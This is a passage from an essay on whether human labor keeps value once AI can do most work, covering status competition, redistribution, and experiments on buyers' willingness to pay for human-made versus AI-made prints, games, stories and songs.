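Trammell thinks competition for status is one more reason to expect a low labor share. The rich will bid up the price of human work, but also of everything else in short supply. They can also compete by owning impressive assets, such as sports teams and rocket companies. Hiring an entourage to show off makes a person poorer, but owning the most robots makes them richer, so people who compete by owning robots will hold more of the wealth over time. Once machines can build other machines without human help, two people competing to own the most robots could be enough to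 drive labor's share to zero.

Even buyers who want to show off don't have to hire anyone. Owning a beachfront plot or one of ten numbered watches excludes other people, and supplying either takes little or no labor. The T-shirt experiments support this objection, since exclusion alone raised the bids.

Imas's best reply is that buyers don't believe a machine-made limited edition is scarce, because they know the machine could always make more. His experiment with Mandel on art prints is some evidence for that. Human time is different, since nobody can add hours to a particular tailor's week. This is a good answer for numbered watches, but not for beaches or old paintings, because machines can't make more of those either.

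People can also win status from work that nobody pays for. In *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Collier looks at groups whose members didn't get their status from jobs. Courtiers at Versailles fought over rank and ceremonial headgear. The wealthy Midwestern women Susan Ostrander studied in the 1980s got theirs from family and unpaid seats on charity boards. Yet the court at Versailles also held week-long feasts with hundreds of costumed servants, so a contest over inherited rank still created a lot of work, mostly waiting on a small number of people.

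### Who could afford human services

One reader objected that Imas's essay assumes the population will share in the gains from AI. If the population doesn't, most of the customers for human services will be owners of capital, who have only 24 hours a day in which to use them. Suppose 100 people each buy one hour of human service a day. If two of them come to hold all the income, each would have to buy 50 hours a day to sustain the same amount of work, which they could do only by having several people serve them at once.

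Patel raised a related problem. People who earn their living from human services will spend part of their pay on machine-made goods, and machines don't buy human services in return. If relational workers spend 60 cents of each dollar on one another's services, $100 of spending by capital owners supports $250 of relational income. If they spend only 30 cents, it supports about $143. In both cases the sector shrinks to nothing without spending by capital owners or the government.

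Trammell replies that modest savings may buy a lot. He told Patel that if machines are productive enough to replace most workers, returns on savings will probably be high, or the prices of machine-made goods will be falling fast. That helps households with some savings but not those with none, and Trammell worries more about poor countries, which own little of the world economy.

Redistribution is the more direct answer. Imas likes the negative income tax because it would guarantee a minimum income as soon as it became law, but he worries that people who depend on government checks will be at the mercy of whoever is in power. Giving everyone shares in companies would reduce that danger, but the returns take time, and someone has to pick the right companies. Either measure would let more people buy human services, though whether they did would still depend on their tastes.

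### The prices nobody has collected

Imas proposes to measure that taste one task at a time. He described to Patel a conjoint analysis, in which people choose between versions of a product that differ in a few features, so that researchers can estimate how much they value each feature. The versions of a service would include one made entirely by machines and one in which a person does a single task.

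Suppose patients would pay $60 for a medical visit with no human involved, $61 if a person filled in the insurance forms, and $90 if a person explained the diagnosis. Having a person explain the diagnosis is then worth $30 to them. The job can survive if that person's time costs $20, but not for most patients if it costs $40. Researchers would also need to know how many patients switch to the machine as the price of the human version rises, because that determines how many people the work could employ.

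Patel pointed out, and Imas agreed, that no survey can cover machine-made goods that don't exist yet, such as a drug that people would keep buying more of because it kept making them healthier.

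## Experiments on whether buyers pay more for human-made work

Researchers have already collected some data on what people will pay for human-made and AI-made art prints, stories, songs and computer games. Imas ran one of the experiments with Graelin Mandel, and his essay relies on it to claim that AI involvement lowers a product's value. People bid real money for physical art prints. Each bidder heard that either a person or AI had made the print, and that it was either the only copy or one of many (500 in the version Imas described to Patel). Each bidder saw only one of these combinations.

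In the essay, Imas wrote that human-made prints were worth 44 percent more when only one copy existed than when there were many, while AI-made prints were worth 21 percent more. So far, the only source for these figures is Imas's own descriptions, which don't include the number of bidders or a margin of error.

The margin matters because Imas's two descriptions don't quite match. In June he told Patel that it made "no difference" how many copies there were of an AI print. Perhaps the 21 percent rise was too small to distinguish from chance, and he was summarizing loosely. If so, the estimate for AI prints is imprecise, and so is the gap between 21 and 44 percent on which the argument depends.

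### Exclusivity or connection

His explanation also differs between the two accounts. In the essay, he writes that AI prints gain less because a machine could always make more, so they never feel exclusive. In the conversation with Patel, he said that human-made prints lose value at 500 copies because the buyer no longer feels a connection with the artist, and he stressed that people want empathy and contact as well as scarce things.

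These explanations predict different results. If buyers want exclusivity, an AI print should gain as much value as a human-made one once they believe that nobody can make another, for example because the seller has destroyed the file. A human-made print should also become more valuable when more people want it and can't have it, as in the experiments with Madarász. If buyers want connection, believing that nobody can make another will add little to the AI print's value, and the number of people who miss out shouldn't matter. Learning about the artist should raise the price.

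People may not need a one-of-a-kind work to feel a connection, either. In *Someday we will all be artists*, Imas describes discovering the band Geese, playing the album over and over, and reading everything he could find about the band, and he says the songs took on a different meaning. Millions of people can do the same with the same recording. In *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026) found across six studies that art seems more authentic when it appears to reveal its creator's experience, emotions and intentions. They argue that this explains why replicas can sometimes feel authentic. The studies were about authenticity rather than payment, but they suggest that people can feel some of the connection through a copy.

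If buyers still feel connected to the maker when they get a copy, demand for human-made work will support fewer jobs. One musician can satisfy a million listeners, so the money goes to a few stars. Many people will find work only if buyers want a person's individual attention or an object that a person made for them alone.

### Computer games designed with and without people

*Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against a human premium. It cites Imas's essay among its sources for the idea that buyers want a human involved. Its three studies involved 1,025 people in the United States. In the first, 296 people each designed three computer games and then bid on games from other participants. Designers started with a plain black-and-white game, such as one resembling Tetris, and sent three rounds of requests to an AI coding agent, testing the game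 between rounds. For the AI-designed games, a language model sent a single request to the same coding agent and couldn't test the result or ask for changes.

Buyers tried each redesigned game and the basic game it was based on. They then bid up to $1 to play the redesigned game instead of the basic one for at least a minute. The bidding used the same kind of random-price rule that Imas and Madarász used for T-shirts. On average, buyers bid $0.47 for AI-designed games and $0.37 for human-designed ones.

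Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 180 professional game developers, graphic designers and content creators to design games, and 549 new buyers to bid on them. Buyers rated the professionals' games higher than the amateurs', but they too bid more for the AI's games, and rated those more fun, more creative and more polished. The best human games didn't stand out either. Before seeing the AI's idea, amateurs had predicted that their own games would beat the AI's by 9 cents, and professionals by 17 cents. Both groups changed their minds as soon as they read the idea. People who had watched the AI at work then designed better games, but still not as good as the AI's.

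These bids don't show whether buyers care who designed a game, because a better game should sell for more whoever designed it. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore told some buyers who had designed each game and left others to guess. If buyers value a human designer, the gap in bids favoring AI-designed games should shrink when buyers know who designed them. Across the studies, AI-designed games drew bids 6.8 cents higher without labels and 6.0 cents higher with them, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.79).

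The buyers noticed the labels, since they correctly recalled the designer for 92.8 percent of the games. Without labels, they couldn't tell AI-designed games from human-designed ones. They gave AI-designed games a 59.3 percent chance of having a human designer and human-designed games a 58.2 percent chance. Telling some buyers that the human designer would receive the amount they bid made no difference. Buyers in the first study showed no clear preference for human designers, even though they had just designed games themselves and knew how much effort it took.

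The experiment does not rule out a modest premium for human-made work. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 6 cents either way, so labels could have raised bids for human-designed games relative to AI-designed ones by as much as 7 cents, nearly a fifth of the typical bid for a human-designed game. In the first study alone, the AI's lead fell from 11.8 cents without labels to 7.5 cents with them, a change that could also be due to chance. But to keep human designers in business, the premium would have to exceed the AI's lead in quality plus its cost savings.

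A more serious limitation is that an AI wrote the code for every game. The labels told buyers whether a game came from an AI alone or from a participant working with an AI. If Imas is right that AI involvement itself undermines value, the human-designed games had lost much of their appeal before the bidding started. Experiments from 2023 in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* partly support this, because people valued AI-labeled art less even when the AI had only assisted a human artist.

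Imas can't rely too heavily on this defense, because it also applies to his example of a doctor whose only remaining job is talking to patients. If a person's contribution loses its appeal whenever AI does the technical work, the doctor has the same problem as the game designers. Imas's argument requires patients to value the conversation separately from the technical work.

The games also gave buyers little to feel connected to. Each game was different, but buyers paid for about a minute of play rather than the only copy, and they knew the designer only as another participant. Conlon and Schwardmann write that familiarity between particular producers and buyers might have more effect than a label. They expect their result to apply to creative work that supports many mid-level jobs, but are less sure about music and books, where a few stars dominate.

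### What people say they would pay

People express a much stronger preference for human work when they don't have to spend money. In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for AI-made work, and 27.1 percent said they would not. The percentage doesn't measure how much more they would pay, since a person who would add one cent counts the same as one who would pay double.

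Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, compared opinions with behavior in an experiment on 654 people. They had ChatGPT write a short story in the style of the author Jason Brown and labeled it as the work of either AI or a person. They wrote in Stuff (2025) that people said they preferred human writing, but most gave up the same amount of time and money to read the story under either label. Almost 40 percent said they would have paid less for an AI story. The experiment is better evidence than the survey of a gap between what people say and what they pay, because it measured both in the same people and for the same story.

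Tom Lane, Harry Pickard and Matthew Walker auctioned art prints in a laboratory and reported, in the title of their 2025 paper, "consumer indifference between human and AI production." With Timo Heinrich, they then designed a larger online version with about 1,000 bidders, which led to the working paper *A Silver Lining?* (2026). Their plan for the study, *Valuing AI Art* (2026), added mugs printed with haiku. Before the auctions, they would select pictures and poems whose origin people couldn't guess, and match the human-made and AI-made ones on how much people said they would pay. Each bidder would see only human-made or only AI-made works, and would know which. Despite the earlier result, they predicted that people would bid less for AI-made prints and mugs.

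Showing each bidder only one kind of work may hide a preference for human-made work. According to Columbia Business School, people in the 2023 experiments valued human work more highly when they saw it beside work labeled as AI-made. The school therefore advises human artists to protect their prices by contrasting their work clearly with AI-made pieces. But contrast doesn't explain the other results. Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers could come across both kinds of game and showed no clear premium, while Imas and Mandel's bidders each saw only one kind of print and, by Imas's account, still paid much more if it was human-made.

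### Songs that anyone can copy

Songs help separate connection from exclusivity, because listening to a recording doesn't keep anyone else from hearing it. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance songs, some by people and some by AI. Only some listeners learned which were which. Listeners rated the AI songs higher, but when they knew a song came from AI, they were less inclined to hear it again and willing to pay less for it.

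A lost connection with a musician could explain that drop, but exclusivity can't. The drop came mainly from pop listeners. In another 2024 experiment, which used only electronic dance music, the AI label didn't lower ratings. Pop fans may care more about the person singing, but that is a guess. Friedrichsen and colleagues don't say whether listeners paid with real money, so their result may partly reflect the same gap that Abel and Johnson found.

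### When buyers don't know who made it

*Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews a large body of experiments in which people rated the same painting as less beautiful and less valuable when they thought a machine had made it, even when they said they couldn't tell AI and human paintings apart. The paper also reports that people tend to believe a human made the AI art they love. A taste for human work therefore helps human workers only if buyers can recognize that work. Without reliable labels, the best AI work can also sell for the extra amount buyers pay for human work.

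Labels don't necessarily hurt AI sellers. MIT Sloan describes research by Yunhao Zhang and a colleague in which people who knew the source favored human-made content but showed no aversion to AI-made content. If that holds more widely, a trustworthy "made by a human" label is worth more to workers than a warning on AI products. Friedrichsen and colleagues point out that mandatory labeling also has gaps, since the European Union's AI Act lets a musician use AI-written lyrics without a label as long as a person keeps final control.

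Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied an online image marketplace before and after it admitted AI-made images, which were labeled as such. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes in a group affected by a policy with changes in a similar unaffected group. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they concluded that some customers bought AI images instead of human-made ones, that consumers benefited, and that there was no case for a ban. Some buyers may still have preferred human-made images, but too few to protect human sellers from the competition.

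| Study | Product | Payment | Did buyers know the maker? | Only copy or copyable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imas and Mandel | Art prints | Real | Yes | Both | Being the only copy added 44% for human-made, 21% for AI-made |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A minute of a computer game | Real | Some did | Copyable | AI ahead by 6.8 cents unlabeled, 6.0 cents labeled |
| Abel and Johnson | A short story | Real | Researchers varied the label | Copyable | Most spent the same under either label |
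| Lane, Pickard and Walker | Art prints | Real | Yes | Copyable | Indifference |
| Goldberg and Lam | Images sold online | Real | Yes | Copyable | AI images replaced some human ones |
| Friedrichsen and colleagues | Songs | Not specified | Some did | Copyable | Willingness to pay fell when listeners knew AI made the song |
| *Struggle Premium* | Creative work in general | Stated | Yes | Not specified | 72.9% would pay more for human-made work |

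Among the studies with real payments, only Imas and Mandel's shows a clear human premium, and it is the only one that offered some buyers the sole copy. Lane and colleagues also sold physical prints, so a physical object alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce a premium. This fits the idea that buyers pay more for human work when it is one of a kind. But the pattern depends on one experiment, which has no published margin of error and may have differed from the others in ways that Imas hasn't described.

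### Care and teaching

The goods in all of these studies were pictures, writing, songs or games, while most of the jobs Imas expects to last are in services such as care and teaching. The premium could be larger for services, because a patient talking to a nurse knows for certain that a person is there and has that nurse's attention, which no one can copy or resell. *Beauty Is Human* cites research in which people resisted algorithms for tasks they considered subjective, a label that may fit comforting a patient better than reading a scan. It also cites evidence that people welcome advice from algorithms in some fields, so the premium could vary widely between parts of the same job.

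Imas's proposed surveys could measure those differences task by task, but Abel and Johnson's readers show that people may not act on the preferences they state. Patients who say they would pay $30 more for a human doctor may not actually pay it. To avoid this problem, the choices would have to involve real appointments and real money.
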